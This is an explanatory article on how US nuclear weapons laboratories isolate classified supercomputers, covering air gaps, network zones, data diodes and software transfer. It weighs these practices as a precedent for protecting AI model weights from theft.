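# Classified supercomputing at US nuclear weapons laboratories as a precedent for isolated AI training

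## What the weapons laboratories compute, and why AI developers look to them

The United States designs and looks after its nuclear weapons at three national laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, based in Albuquerque. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive itself, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts that make it a usable weapon. Contractors run all three for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy. For decades the laboratories' scientists have simulated nuclear weapons on classified computers that have no connection to the internet. Some people who worry about the theft of advanced AI systems cite that record to argue that companies could train AI models in the same way.

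The laboratories are busy even though the US arsenal is old. NNSA has seven warhead modernisation programmes running at once and about 60,000 people across its laboratories, plants and other sites, according to *Weapons Activities*, the Department of Energy's budget justification for fiscal year 2027. The government also reports to the President and Congress every year on whether the existing weapons are still reliable, and laboratory scientists supply the technical judgement behind it.

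### Simulation after 1992

Until 1992, the United States could test directly whether a nuclear weapon worked by exploding one under the Nevada desert. That year the government suspended testing as a matter of policy but kept the option of resuming it, so "moratorium" is more exact than "ban", the word officials often use. Stockpile stewardship replaced the tests. It tries to assess the weapons using old test records, experiments that produce no nuclear explosion, and computer models. The simulation program began in 1995, according to Wikipedia's *Advanced Strategic Computing Initiative*, and is now called Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC).

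The plutonium and explosives in a warhead that worked in 1985 have since aged, and some of its materials are no longer easy to buy. The Department of Energy wants a new binder for one high explosive, PBX 9502, because of supply problems with the fluorinated chemicals in the present one. Before 1992, a designer facing a change like that could ask for a nuclear test as a last resort. Designers now have to calculate whether the altered weapon would still perform, and defend the calculation to colleagues who can't check it against a new test.

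The laboratories do get new data. In subcritical experiments at the Nevada site, scientists drive plutonium with high explosives, using an amount or arrangement of plutonium that can't sustain a chain reaction. The results help them test parts of the physics in their programs. But nobody measures the performance of a complete exploding weapon, so scientists have to use simulation to combine the separate pieces of evidence. Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* quotes Rob Neely, who directs weapon simulation and computing at Livermore, as saying that his staff want their models detailed enough to include manufacturing imperfections, environmental conditions and hostile environments.

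### What the programme pays for

Congress gave ASC $866 million for fiscal 2026, roughly 4 per cent of NNSA's weapons budget, and the Department of Energy has asked for about $910 million for 2027. The money goes to seven subprogrammes, whose funding is shown here in millions of dollars.

| Subprogramme | What the money buys | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Integrated Codes | Programs that simulate whole weapons | 181.9 | 184.8 |
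| Physics and Engineering Models | Models and databases of materials and physical processes | 109.5 | 110.8 |
| Verification and Validation | Checks on the accuracy of codes and models | 74.5 | 75.1 |
| Computational Systems and Software Environment | Supercomputers, storage and system software | 258.6 | 263.7 |
| Facility Operations and User Support | Buildings, power, networks, cybersecurity and help desks | 221.5 | 222.4 |
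| Capabilities for Nuclear Intelligence | Tools and training for assessing foreign weapons work | 20.0 | 23.0 |
| Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security | AI tools and computing for the weapons programme | 0 | 30.0 |
| Total | | 866.0 | 909.8 |

The zero for AI in 2026 is a little misleading because a separate tax and spending law provided $106 million for that work. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Tables* (2026) lists Livermore's share of the regular ASC money for 2026 as $238 million, a bit more than a quarter of the total.

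Machines and their facilities take up more than half of the 2026 budget. About two-fifths goes to the codes, the physics models and the people who check them. Staff verify that a program solves its equations precisely. They also validate it by comparing its results with real-world observations, because a program can solve the wrong equations without error. What AI developers might copy therefore includes both an isolated supercomputer and a permanent staff who write software, repair it and debate its accuracy inside the classified environment.

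Although the laboratories are isolated, their computers come from commercial manufacturers. The Department of Energy acknowledges that ASC built its capabilities on technology available on the open market over the past two decades, and that the programme must keep its codes working as the industry moves towards other customers.

### What a weapons code is

"Weapons code" can mean just the simulation program, but for security purposes it makes more sense to think of a set of files. *Statement for the Record* (Reno and Freeh, 2000) divides these into source codes, input files and data files. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh gave the statement to Congress in defense of the prosecution of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had copied such files to portable tapes.

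The source code contains the instructions for simulating a nuclear explosion. An input file, also called an input deck, describes one device, including its exact dimensions and geometry. The data files hold nuclear test results, yield calculations and the properties of the materials inside a weapon.

The program, input files, materials data and test records are so valuable because a physicist can use them together. She gives the program an input file describing a device, and the program draws on the materials data to predict how the device would behave. If the United States once exploded that device, she can compare the prediction with what the instruments recorded. Agreement across many old tests gives her some reason to trust the program on an altered device that nobody has tested. An input file alone is more like a very precise drawing, and without test data she has little way of knowing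 when the program's answers are wrong.

Citing an expert from Los Alamos, Reno and Freeh told Congress that Lee's files represented the laboratory's complete design capability at the time, the product of about 50 years of work and hundreds of billions of dollars. Only two secure computer systems in the world had held the whole collection. Some of the codes also came in a version for machines other than supercomputers, which would have made them easier for a thief to use.

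Stephen Younger, then the associate director for nuclear weapons at Los Alamos, testified that the files could, in the wrong hands, "change the global strategic balance". He also said they would need someone who knew how to use them, a condition that retellings tend to omit. Younger was speaking at a hearing on whether Lee should get bail, and Reno and Freeh were defending their handling of a case that had gone badly for them. The Globalist's *Shanghaied in Los Alamos* later placed Younger's remarks among the most outrageous statements made against Lee, and defence experts disputed how much of the material was really secret.

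Even if the courtroom claims were greatly exaggerated, the files took decades and a long series of nuclear tests to produce, yet one person could copy them onto tape.

### The terms of separation

Most of these files fall under a legal category called Restricted Data. It covers information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has released the information. Restricted Data can be Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Anyone who works with classified nuclear weapons data needs a Q clearance, which the Department of Energy grants after a background investigation.

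A classified network is one that officials have approved to hold classified information and that is kept separate from the internet and from a laboratory's own unclassified networks. An air gap is the absence of any connection between a protected system and less trusted ones. A classified network can span several sites if encryption protects the links between them, and the air gap then separates the whole network from everything outside it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) Program* explains that staff at each of the three laboratories can use the largest machines at the other two.

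A model's weights are the closest AI equivalent to a weapons code. They are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The files can reach terabytes in size, but copying them would be trivial for a person with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Developers have other secrets too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights from the methods and design know-how that improve AI systems, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation.

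Discussions of how well to protect weights usually use a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Security Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs and scattershot attacks. Security Level 5, or SL5, is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states, whose experts may be years ahead of publicly known techniques, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

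AI Frontiers describes attackers of this kind as organisations of more than 1,000 people that could, in addition to hacking, recruit a developer's employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or study a data centre's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the models inside. An air gap helps against some of these methods but does very little about a recruited employee. SL5 is therefore a standard of protection, and an air gap is one possible means of reaching it.

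### The argument from precedent

The case for treating the laboratories as a precedent is that they have combined isolation with first-rate computational research, so a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) could do the same. For decades, scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore have used isolated machines to write, run and revise files that a hostile state would very much like to have. Over the same period, the laboratories have operated some of the fastest computers in the world.

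Today's weapons laboratories are a better comparison for AI companies than wartime Los Alamos, which calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI" usually bring to mind. The wartime laboratory had fences, code names and monitored mail, but no computer network to protect. Its successors have to keep valuable files away from thieves while thousands of people use them, which is much closer to an AI company's problem.

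The hardware is also similar. When Livermore dedicated its classified machine El Capitan in January 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that such computers and AI training systems use "basically the same building blocks" in different configurations (Axios, *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer*). AMD sells chips for both, so she had a reason to stress the similarity, but few people are better placed to know.

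It is less clear how much isolation the argument calls for. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not require a whole company to work inside a sealed facility, because most employees do not need direct access to the weights of the most advanced model. People can cite the laboratories as a precedent for isolating only a small group and the machines that hold the weights, or for moving all of a company's research onto a classified network, which would be far harder for the company.

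The argument also assumes both that good research went on at the laboratories and that the secrets stayed there, and the first could be true without the second. Critics of the laboratories' security dispute the second, and if secrets did get out despite the isolation, the laboratories look more like a warning than a model. In May 1999 the Cox Committee, a select committee of the House of Representatives, reported that China had stolen classified information on seven US warheads. Three weeks later the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the Department of Energy a "dysfunctional bureaucracy", as the Congressional Research Service (2000) records, and Congress responded by creating NNSA. Lee's tapes came to light in the same period, and at least seven were still missing when Reno and Freeh testified. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* makes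 the more general point that even classified weapons systems on air-gapped networks are not immune to cyberattack.

Other sceptics accept that the laboratories do fine work in isolation but doubt that AI companies could do the same. Part of the difference is data. Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* that industry built its large models with vast datasets from the internet, whereas weapons scientists have relatively few full-scale experiments and a limited stock of underground tests. Weapons scientists also expect much tighter limits on error than most commercial users would. Working methods that suit a small, secret body of data may not suit a company that trains on a large part of the public web.

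Nobody sells public access to a weapons code, but an AI company typically earns its money by letting the public send questions to its models. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that attackers could not extract sensitive information from it. Attackers may not even need the model's weights, because they can capture some of its ability through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers.

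Staffing may be harder still. A government background check can take months or years, and by some counts nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, which could make it difficult for them to get clearances. Those who did qualify would have other offers. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work for a startup instead.

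## How the classified machines are kept apart from other networks

The classified supercomputers are disconnected from the internet, but not from the other laboratories. A weapons scientist at Livermore can log in to a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, in another state, and copy files back to her own laboratory. The classified side has its own private network, storage, workstations and email.

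### The layers around a classified machine

The outer layers of protection are guards, locked buildings and security clearances. Users also need a work reason to see particular data. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory limits its secure computing facility to information no higher than Secret Restricted Data, which rules out Top Secret files. Within that limit, it accepts two special categories of weapons data, Sigma 15 and Sigma 18, which people may see only with further approval.

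Inside the building, the classified side has its own copy of nearly everything. *Red Storm Infrastructure* (Ballance, Noe and colleagues, 2005) describes this arrangement for Red Storm, a Sandia supercomputer that served both a classified and an unclassified network. Most services on the unclassified network, such as logins, email and web pages, had an equivalent on the classified one. Sandia bought two computer clusters for storing results and turning them into pictures, each with its own tape archive. It also set up two servers for compiling (turning source code into runnable programs), one for classified codes and one for the rest.

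The separation extends to scientists' desktop computers. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SNL Internal Webpages*, someone at Los Alamos who wants to use Sandia's classified network has to start from a "red" workstation, meaning one on Los Alamos's own classified network. An ordinary office computer has no route to the classified machine, so someone who does both classified and unclassified work has to keep switching between two separate systems.

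### Open, restricted and classified zones

Each laboratory also divides up its unclassified computing, so there are at least three levels, counting classified computing. The names of the levels differ between laboratories.

| Laboratory | Easiest for outsiders to reach | Unclassified but more restricted | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | Collaboration Zone | Restricted Zone | Secure Computing Facility |
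| Los Alamos | Turquoise network | Yellow network | Red network |
| Sandia | Open network | Restricted network | Classified network |

Users can reach most of the Collaboration Zone at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory directly from the public internet. To reach the Restricted Zone, they must use a virtual private network (an encrypted connection from an outside computer to an internal network) or connect from an equivalent network at one of the other two laboratories. They can reach the Secure Computing Facility only from specific networks, according to the laboratory's *Access Prerequisites*.

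The government doesn't want much of its unclassified information published. Scientists may keep export-controlled files in the Collaboration Zone, along with most kinds of controlled unclassified information, a broad label for sensitive material that isn't classified. Sensitive unclassified nuclear information and information about the Navy's reactors belong in the Restricted Zone instead. Classified information is forbidden in both zones.

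Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory separated its Collaboration Zone from a new Restricted Zone because it wanted to admit more people. In *Bulletin 465*, its computing centre told users that it would start admitting foreign nationals from countries the government regards as sensitive, and that it would move some machines into the Restricted Zone. It dropped the private-network requirement for the Collaboration Zone but limited connections from there back to staff desktops. Users also can't connect from a Collaboration Zone machine to a Restricted Zone one, according to the laboratory's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*. An intruder who takes over an account in the Collaboration Zone, the easiest to enter, should therefore find it hard to reach staff desktops or the Restricted Zone from there.

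The two unclassified zones still share some equipment, including storage, through a third area that Livermore calls the Infrastructure Zone. By contrast, Livermore treats the Secure Computing Facility as an entirely separate computing centre and describes it as physically isolated from the open one. A mistaken firewall rule might let the wrong person into the Restricted Zone, but it wouldn't open the classified facility, because no ordinary network connection links that facility to the open centre. Files move between the two centres only through special transfer procedures.

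Los Alamos was already using its three network colours by 2011, when Mohd-Yusof explained them to a geoscience workshop in *High-Performance Computing at Los Alamos*. An authorised user can log in to the turquoise gateway from anywhere with a passcode from a small electronic card, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Connecting LANL HPC Platforms*. The turquoise network also has a restricted section, which people in Livermore's Restricted Zone can enter directly. Visitors who come through the gateway to Sandia's restricted network need two passcodes, one from a security key that Sandia issues and one from their home laboratory's card.

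### Encrypted links between the laboratories

To use a classified machine at Los Alamos, a scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory first logs in to a classified machine at Livermore. She then obtains a Kerberos credential, a temporary digital proof of identity, and uses it to open a session on a Los Alamos machine without another password. As of October 2025, Livermore listed two such Los Alamos machines, Crossroads and Tycho. She can copy large files between the laboratories over a network called SecureNet, using shared scripts that they provide.

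Equipment at the sending laboratory encrypts the data before it leaves, and equipment at the receiving end decrypts it. Anyone who tapped the line in between would collect only encrypted traffic.

These links are older than the modern simulation programme. By 1989 Los Alamos was offering classified computing, up to the Secret level, to distant users over encrypted lines. By 2005 Sandia had 2.5-gigabit-per-second links to Livermore and Los Alamos. Ballance and colleagues described this network as one of the fastest encrypted long-distance production networks known from the open literature, and reported that users had sustained transfers of 200 megabytes per second over 1,100 miles.

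At that rate a terabyte takes about 83 minutes. Sandia wanted Red Storm to send data to its own storage cluster, in the same group of buildings, 125 times faster. The long-distance links were good enough for running jobs remotely and fetching the results, but not for joining machines at different sites into one big computer. They would still have been fast enough for a thief to copy three terabytes of model weights in a little over four hours, using equipment that is now two decades old.

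Much less is public about the encryption equipment or the lines' routes and current speeds. However, a Los Alamos storage diagram for Trinity, another of its classified machines, shows the laboratory's red network connected to an outside network labelled "DisCom Net" (Los Alamos National Laboratory).

Cielo was a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos in the early 2010s. Staff from Los Alamos and Sandia ran it together for scientists at all three nuclear weapons laboratories. *Cielo Computational Environment Usage Model* (Vigil, Ballance and Haskell, 2012) describes itself as a kind of contract with those users. Among other things, the operators had to demonstrate that users could move files between Cielo and the storage systems at their home sites.

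The laboratories share more than supercomputers. NNSA chose Sandia to build a classified cloud service that would give everyone on the classified network email and collaboration tools, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Information & Security Engineering*. The service would let people at different sites write to each other and work on the same documents without leaving that network.

All this makes isolation easier to work with, but it also makes each laboratory depend on the others' security. Los Alamos and Sandia users can enter Livermore's secure facility with credentials from their own laboratories (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory), so Livermore relies on those laboratories to vet their users properly and protect their accounts. An attacker with a stolen account at one site might be able to reach machines at another, and the air gap wouldn't prevent this because the whole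 attack would take place on the classified side.

### Moving the processors while the disks stay put

Two of Sandia's supercomputers could do both classified and unclassified work. Engineers set them up so that both kinds of work used the same expensive processors but separate storage.

ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia in the mid-1990s, was the first of these machines and the first computer to pass a trillion calculations per second on the standard supercomputing test. *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* (Mattson and Henry, 1998) explains that the machine was shaped by the security rule that once a disk had held classified data, nobody could ever attach it to an outside network. Any machine used on both classified and outside networks would therefore need two sets of disks.

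Intel put most of the processors in the middle of the machine and a smaller block at each end. Each end had its own one-terabyte disk system and its own management station. A row of "disconnect cabinets" between the middle and each end let staff physically unplug the cables connecting the two sections.

To switch the middle of the machine from unclassified work to a weapons calculation, Sandia staff would unplug its cables to the unclassified end and connect it to the classified end. The unclassified end could keep running as a small separate computer, with its disks still available to its users. In normal operation, one set of cabinets always cut the machine in two, as the same engineers wrote in an earlier paper (Mattson and Henry, *The ASCI Option Red Supercomputer*).

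Red Storm, which Sandia developed with the manufacturer Cray in the early 2000s, used the same layout on a larger scale. About a quarter of its processors normally did classified work, another quarter did unclassified work, and the half in the middle could be assigned to either, so one network usually had about three-quarters of the machine. Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm* (2006) lists the original configuration as 2,688 processors and more than 200 terabytes of disk at each end, with 4,992 processors in the middle. Sandia could also give the whole machine to one side. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia-designed supercomputer ranked world's most efficient in two of six categories* reports that one researcher who had all of it for a single large job finished a year's worth of calculations in a month.

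The processing cabinets contained no hard drives, so staff could switch the middle section without moving any disks. Ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a processor is much easier to hand over than a disk. Sandia called the feature the Red-Black Switch. Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm Case Study* (2019) describes the division between the two halves as a physical air gap.

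Sandia switched one machine between classified and unclassified work because its programmers did almost all of their code development on the unclassified side, while much of the heavy calculation was classified. The simulation programme also had to give outside partners access to a large unclassified machine. In *Architectural Requirements for the Red Storm Computing System*, Tomkins and Camp (2003) concluded that switching was the only practical way to meet both needs. Two full-size supercomputers would certainly have cost more than one, though Tomkins and Camp had some interest in that conclusion because they were specifying a machine they wanted to build.

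Sandia retired Red Storm in 2012. Its successors at the three laboratories mostly follow a simpler pattern, starting on an unclassified network and then moving permanently to the classified one.

### From open science to classified work

El Capitan, at Livermore, is the best-known recent example. In 2021, staff began installing five small early versions of it, on which scientists from all three laboratories ran real programs to find faults before the full machine arrived. Administrators planned to use one of the five, Hetchy, to test software updates before installing them on El Capitan once it was in service, according to Auten and Epperly in *The Road to El Capitan*.

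Engineers from AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied El Capitan, worked alongside Livermore staff during its assembly. By December 2024 the machine was running, with a peak speed of 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 quintillion calculations per second. *Introducing El Capitan* (Science & Technology Review, 2024) reported some early results, including a simulation of swirling fluids that used 256 of the machine's nodes (groups of processors).

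It makes sense to test a new supercomputer on an unclassified network first. The machine has thousands of parts that have never worked together, and the people who understand them best are often the manufacturer's engineers. During unclassified testing, those engineers can look at error messages and send them to colleagues without first asking whether the messages contain secrets. The laboratory also gets some useful science out of the test period.

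Livermore officials told reporters on a press tour in December 2024 that El Capitan would join the classified network in mid-March 2025 (Salem, 2024, *Wrap up*). On that schedule, the machine would begin its classified work about two months after Livermore dedicated it in January.

Livermore's Sequoia also did unclassified work first, a decade earlier. Outside researchers, including a Stanford team that modelled jet engine noise, used it in early 2013, before the laboratory switched it to classified weapons calculations. Sandia did the same with supporting equipment. It used the storage and graphics cluster for Red Storm's classified side for unclassified work from autumn 2004 and moved it to classified work in June 2005, according to slides by Ballance.

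The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos opened in April 2024 and spent about a year on unclassified science. In May 2025, the laboratory announced that Venado was moving to a classified network, where the laboratory has installed models from OpenAI. Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computation there, said that the laboratory had always planned the move and that it "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI" (Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025)).

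Scientists doing unclassified work lose access to a machine once it moves permanently to the classified network, so Livermore bought a smaller companion for El Capitan, called Tuolumne. It uses the same kind of processor and has a peak speed of nearly 300 petaflops, a little over a tenth of El Capitan's. That makes it more powerful than Sierra, the classified machine that El Capitan was due to replace. Livermore's scientists use Tuolumne for astrophysics, energy research and the search for treatments for disease. Bronis de Supinski, the chief technology officer of Livermore's computing centre, also expected it to handle climate and earthquake modelling. He said the centre might occasionally provide short runs on "the big system" if there was a particular case for them (Shilov, in *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance*).

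Weapons programmers also benefit from the unclassified companion, Tuolumne. One team ran a fusion simulation on 64 of its nodes to prepare its code for bigger runs on El Capitan. Researchers use RZAdams, another unclassified sibling, for work on conventional weapons and fusion. Because the machines share a design, a team can find many of its mistakes on an unclassified system and save its time on El Capitan for calculations that need to run there. A frontier developer that put its largest training cluster behind an air gap would probably want a similar companion outside it.

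El Capitan would be much harder to switch back and forth than Red Storm was. Red Storm's switch depended on having no drives in the processing cabinets, but El Capitan's manufacturer installed fast storage units, nicknamed Rabbits, right beside the processors so that programs can save large amounts of data quickly. A design choice made for speed can therefore make a machine harder to share, though Livermore doesn't give this as its reason for buying Tuolumne.

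The rule about disks still applies when a drive fails or a machine is retired. Computer manufacturers normally take back a failed drive under warranty and send a replacement. For Red Storm, Tomkins and Camp required a special warranty, because failed drives from the classified side could never go back to the manufacturer and Sandia had to destroy them on site. When a laboratory retires a machine, it can't sell the classified disks or move them to an open network, so it has to destroy them or guard them indefinitely.

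### Attacks that reached the unclassified side

Hackers have broken into NNSA computers more than once, and the intrusions that officials have made public involved unclassified systems. In one case, which staff detected in mid-2005, an attacker took a file from an unclassified computer at the agency's service centre in Albuquerque. The file held the names and social security numbers of 1,502 people who worked for NNSA.

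Two later cases were part of much wider hacking campaigns. In December 2020 the Department of Energy said malware hidden in SolarWinds, a widely used network-management product, had reached its business networks but had not affected NNSA's essential national security work. In July 2025 the department said attackers had used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into a small number of its systems, including some at NNSA. Both were early statements from the organisation that was attacked, so they deserve some caution.

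The known breaches are consistent with a working air gap. Attacks over the internet reached machines that had a path to the internet, and the best-known losses from the classified side, such as Lee's tapes, involved people who already had access. But someone may have breached the classified networks without the public learning of it. Officials have to tell employees when someone steals their personal data, but they have good reasons not to disclose a theft of weapons data. An intruder skilled enough to cross an air gap might also avoid detection.

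In the Albuquerque theft, a hacker broke into an unclassified computer and took people's data. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General interviewed 46 people for a 2006 special inquiry report, and none remembered giving the Secretary of Energy the details before June 2006, about a year after staff detected the attack. The people whose data was stolen didn't hear about it for roughly ten months. The Inspector General called the department's handling of the matter "largely dysfunctional" and released only a short summary of the report, which is classified.

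## How code and data cross the classification boundary

A classified supercomputer needs regular supplies of outside software, and its users sometimes want to publish what they find. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) restricts files leaving its classified computers much more than files entering them. Any user with accounts on both the unclassified and classified systems can get permission to send files to the classified side, and a file usually arrives within 15 minutes. Most users can't send anything back, and those who can need two trained reviewers to check each file first.

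The laboratories worry most about losing secrets, which a file on a classified computer might contain and a file on an unclassified one shouldn't. A 2006 Defense Security Service rule reflected this concern. The agency, which oversaw security at defence contractors, required them to treat everything on a classified system as classified at the level officials had approved the system for. Someone who understood the subject had to review a file before anyone could copy it to a lower level.

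### Sending a file up

Livermore's File Interchange Service moves files in both directions between the laboratory's unclassified and classified sides. To send files to the classified side, a scientist needs an account on each side and the approval of a local computer coordinator. LLNL's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* request form, revised in March 2025, also asks for her clearance level and a contact in the programme she works for. This permission doesn't expire.

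She then logs in to a transfer server on the unclassified side and copies her file into a folder named TO. The server refuses connections from outside the laboratory, even over a virtual private network. Within five minutes, software queues the file and then sends it over a one-way electronic link. It appears in a folder named FROM on the classified side, where she logs in again to collect it.

The link's server can hold a terabyte. For very large one-time transfers, Livermore still uses tape, with room for three terabytes. Operators copy the files to tape, carry the tape to the classified server and load it there, usually within four hours. *HPC Infrastructure Security* (Martinez, Connor and colleagues, 2020) mentions scientific data sets of more than 100 terabytes at Los Alamos, over 30 times the capacity of Livermore's tape service.

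Sending files up used to take much more work. In 2006 Livermore moved everything by tape, and files could be no larger than about two gigabytes. Security rules also required two people to carry out and witness each upward transfer, according to LLNL's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual*. Two operators were on duty on weekdays but usually only one at weekends, when a scientist who urgently needed a file could phone the operations office and come over to serve as the second person.

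Livermore later made the one-way link the normal way to move files up to its classified network, with a limit at the time of 10 gigabytes per file (LLNL's *Bulletin 489*). It added a similar link to a second classified network, iSNSI (LLNL's *Bulletin 496*). Files still move from both networks down to unclassified systems only by tape.

### How a one-way link works

A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. It has one circuit that can only send and another that can only receive. Even an attacker who takes over the computers on both sides can't send data backwards through it, because the receiving circuit can't transmit. Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* suggests making a crude version by clipping the return wire on a pair of serial cables.

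Ordinary software is harder to use with a diode because it relies on replies. When a computer receives a file over a normal network, it confirms which pieces have arrived so that the sender can resend any that went missing. Owl, which sells diodes, gets around this by putting an extra computer on each side of the diode. The first exchanges the usual messages with the sender and converts the file into a one-way stream. The second turns the stream back into its original form and starts a new exchange with the destination. In a more secure design, which the US government prefers, the diode's own chips do the conversion.

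Livermore's users get no notice when a file crosses the link to the classified side, so they have to log in there and look. If the file hasn't appeared after 15 minutes, they call a help desk. The older tape service does email them a confirmation.

Grzybowski and Morse (2023), two Sandia engineers, ran into this problem when they automated transfers over a diode. In *The Secure Container Image Mirror*, they compare it to a puzzle about two generals who must attack together but can't rely on their messengers. Half of the transfers took less than about three and a half minutes. When the diode was working badly, a transfer could take up to two and a half days, and the sending side received no report of what had happened.

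Owl advertises speeds of up to 100 gigabits per second with no data loss within the rated capacity. Grzybowski and Morse, who don't name the maker of their diode, planned for occasional corruption but had not yet seen any. Owl says it has developed diodes for more than 25 years, but it doesn't say whether any of its designs came from Sandia. It has sold at least one system to an unnamed US national laboratory. According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl Computing Technologies Deploys Secure Software Update Solution at US National Laboratory* (2017), that system checks software updates and sends them one way into secure networks, so staff don't have to carry them in on USB drives or disks.

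### Building an open-source library without the internet

Suppose a scientist wants to use hypre, a library that solves large systems of equations. On an ordinary computer, she can type one command, and a program called a package manager will download hypre and the other packages it needs. On a classified machine, the same command fails because there is nowhere to download from.

Spack, a package manager that Todd Gamblin created at Livermore more than a decade ago, can build software on the classified side from a mirror, which is a local store of source code. Someone first runs Spack on a computer with internet access to collect all the files, which are then transferred to the classified side. Spack checks the mirror before it tries the internet, according to its *Tutorial setup*.

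Approving a transfer can take much longer than the transfer itself. In *Using Spack on an "air-gapped" system at the labs*, Wilke (2019) asked other Spack users for help with a restricted system that couldn't reach the web. He expected approval to take a week or a month for a complete mirror, but only a few hours for a small update. If he sent a new mirror each week, the approvers would have to start again each time. Wilke didn't say whether the system was classified, so his figures are only a rough guide to the weapons networks.

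Gamblin suggested keeping the mirror in Git, a tool that records every change to a set of files, so that Wilke would know what he had already sent. Gamblin doubted that it was worth sending only the differences, but Wilke disagreed and decided to try a Git feature that packs the new changes into a single file.

Another user in the discussion, Greg Burgreen, already had a routine for this. He builds the software on an internet-connected system, packs the source files that Spack has downloaded into one archive, and copies the archive and a recent version of Spack to the isolated machine. He then unpacks the archive, adds a few lines of configuration to point Spack to the files, and builds everything again. The first build lets him find missing pieces while he can still download them.

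This method fails for some packages because they download more files during the build or later. George Hartzell, also in the discussion, gave the example of Nextflow, a program for managing scientific workflows. It installed only a small starter program and fetched most of the rest when a user first ran it. For an isolated machine, somebody has to find each of these downloads, fetch the files in advance and change the package to use the local copies. AI developers would have the same problem, since many AI libraries fetch models or data the first time a program uses them.

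Building everything from source can also take a long time, so Livermore has set up build caches, which store compiled packages. Spack cryptographically signs each package in a cache by default, according to Spack's *Build Caches*. A user can then check who signed the package and whether anyone has altered it since.

Even if the new library builds successfully, it may give wrong answers because the processors, compiler or supporting libraries may differ from those on the machine where the developer first tried it. The team needs to run test problems with known answers on the classified machine before scientists rely on the library.

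### Containers, patches and compiler bugs

A container packages a program with most of the software it needs, so users don't have to install each piece separately. *Containers on Production HPC Systems* (Warren, 2018) reported that Sandia mostly built containers on unclassified networks and sent them to classified ones through automated transfer services. Warren recommended keeping each transfer to 5 or 10 gigabytes. A container whose operating system and applications were already on Sandia's approved list needed no further software approval, which removed one of the slower steps.

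Grzybowski and Morse automated most of what remained. Their program on the first network looks for new containers that match a set of rules. It then checks the results of a scan for known security flaws and holds back any container with a flaw above a chosen severity. It packs each container that passes into one file and adds a checksum made with a secret key.

On the second network, another program recomputes the checksum. If the two checksums match, the program stores the container in the same place as on the first network, so that users find the same versions on both. By 2023, six teams were using the system and it had moved hundreds of containers. Many interruptions came from the software that stored the containers, which took an average of seven hours to restore after a failure. Grzybowski and Morse call the networks only "1" and "2" and don't give their classification.

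Operating systems need regular patches too. Livermore maintains its own version of Red Hat Linux for the computing clusters at all three weapons laboratories, and chose it for El Capitan. Auten and Epperly report that Livermore's staff package the software, check its quality and manage releases themselves. This lets them control when a patch reaches a machine. Trent D'Hooge, who leads system software for El Capitan, expects this work to let Livermore run the machine for at least ten years, even if the manufacturer loses interest sooner.

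Compilers are more troublesome. Some of Livermore's programs contain millions of lines of code written over 40 years, and John Gyllenhaal, who leads the compiler team, says that codes this large often break compilers. If a bug appears only in a classified code, the manufacturer's best engineer may not have the clearance to see the failing program or its output. The laboratory then has to find a cleared engineer or reproduce the bug in a small unclassified example.

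Livermore used to aim to have at least two manufacturers' compilers on each large machine. If one had a bug, a team could switch to the other while it waited for a fix. This works less well now because most of these compilers are built on the same open-source project, LLVM, and can inherit the same bugs.

### What an upward link can let in

A one-way link into a classified network keeps secrets from flowing back, but it doesn't stop malicious programs from getting in. Livermore makes its users responsible for guarding against viruses, worms and Trojan horses in the files they send. A physicist may be able to vouch for her own input file, but much less so for a large open-source package that dozens of strangers wrote.

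Officials use the broader term "cross-domain solution" for a system that moves data between networks at different security levels. Bachicha (2022), who leads cross-domain work at Sandia, explains in *Birds of a Feather* that such a system can use diodes or people carrying disks. An office of the National Security Agency sets the government's requirements for these systems, oversees their testing and lists the products that comply. Some systems include a guard, which inspects each file and lets it through only if it meets certain rules.

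| Protection | What it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Data flowing back along the link | Malicious code in an incoming file |
| Vulnerability scan | Software with known flaws | New flaws and hidden backdoors |
| Signature or keyed checksum | Tampering after someone signs the file | Tampering before that |
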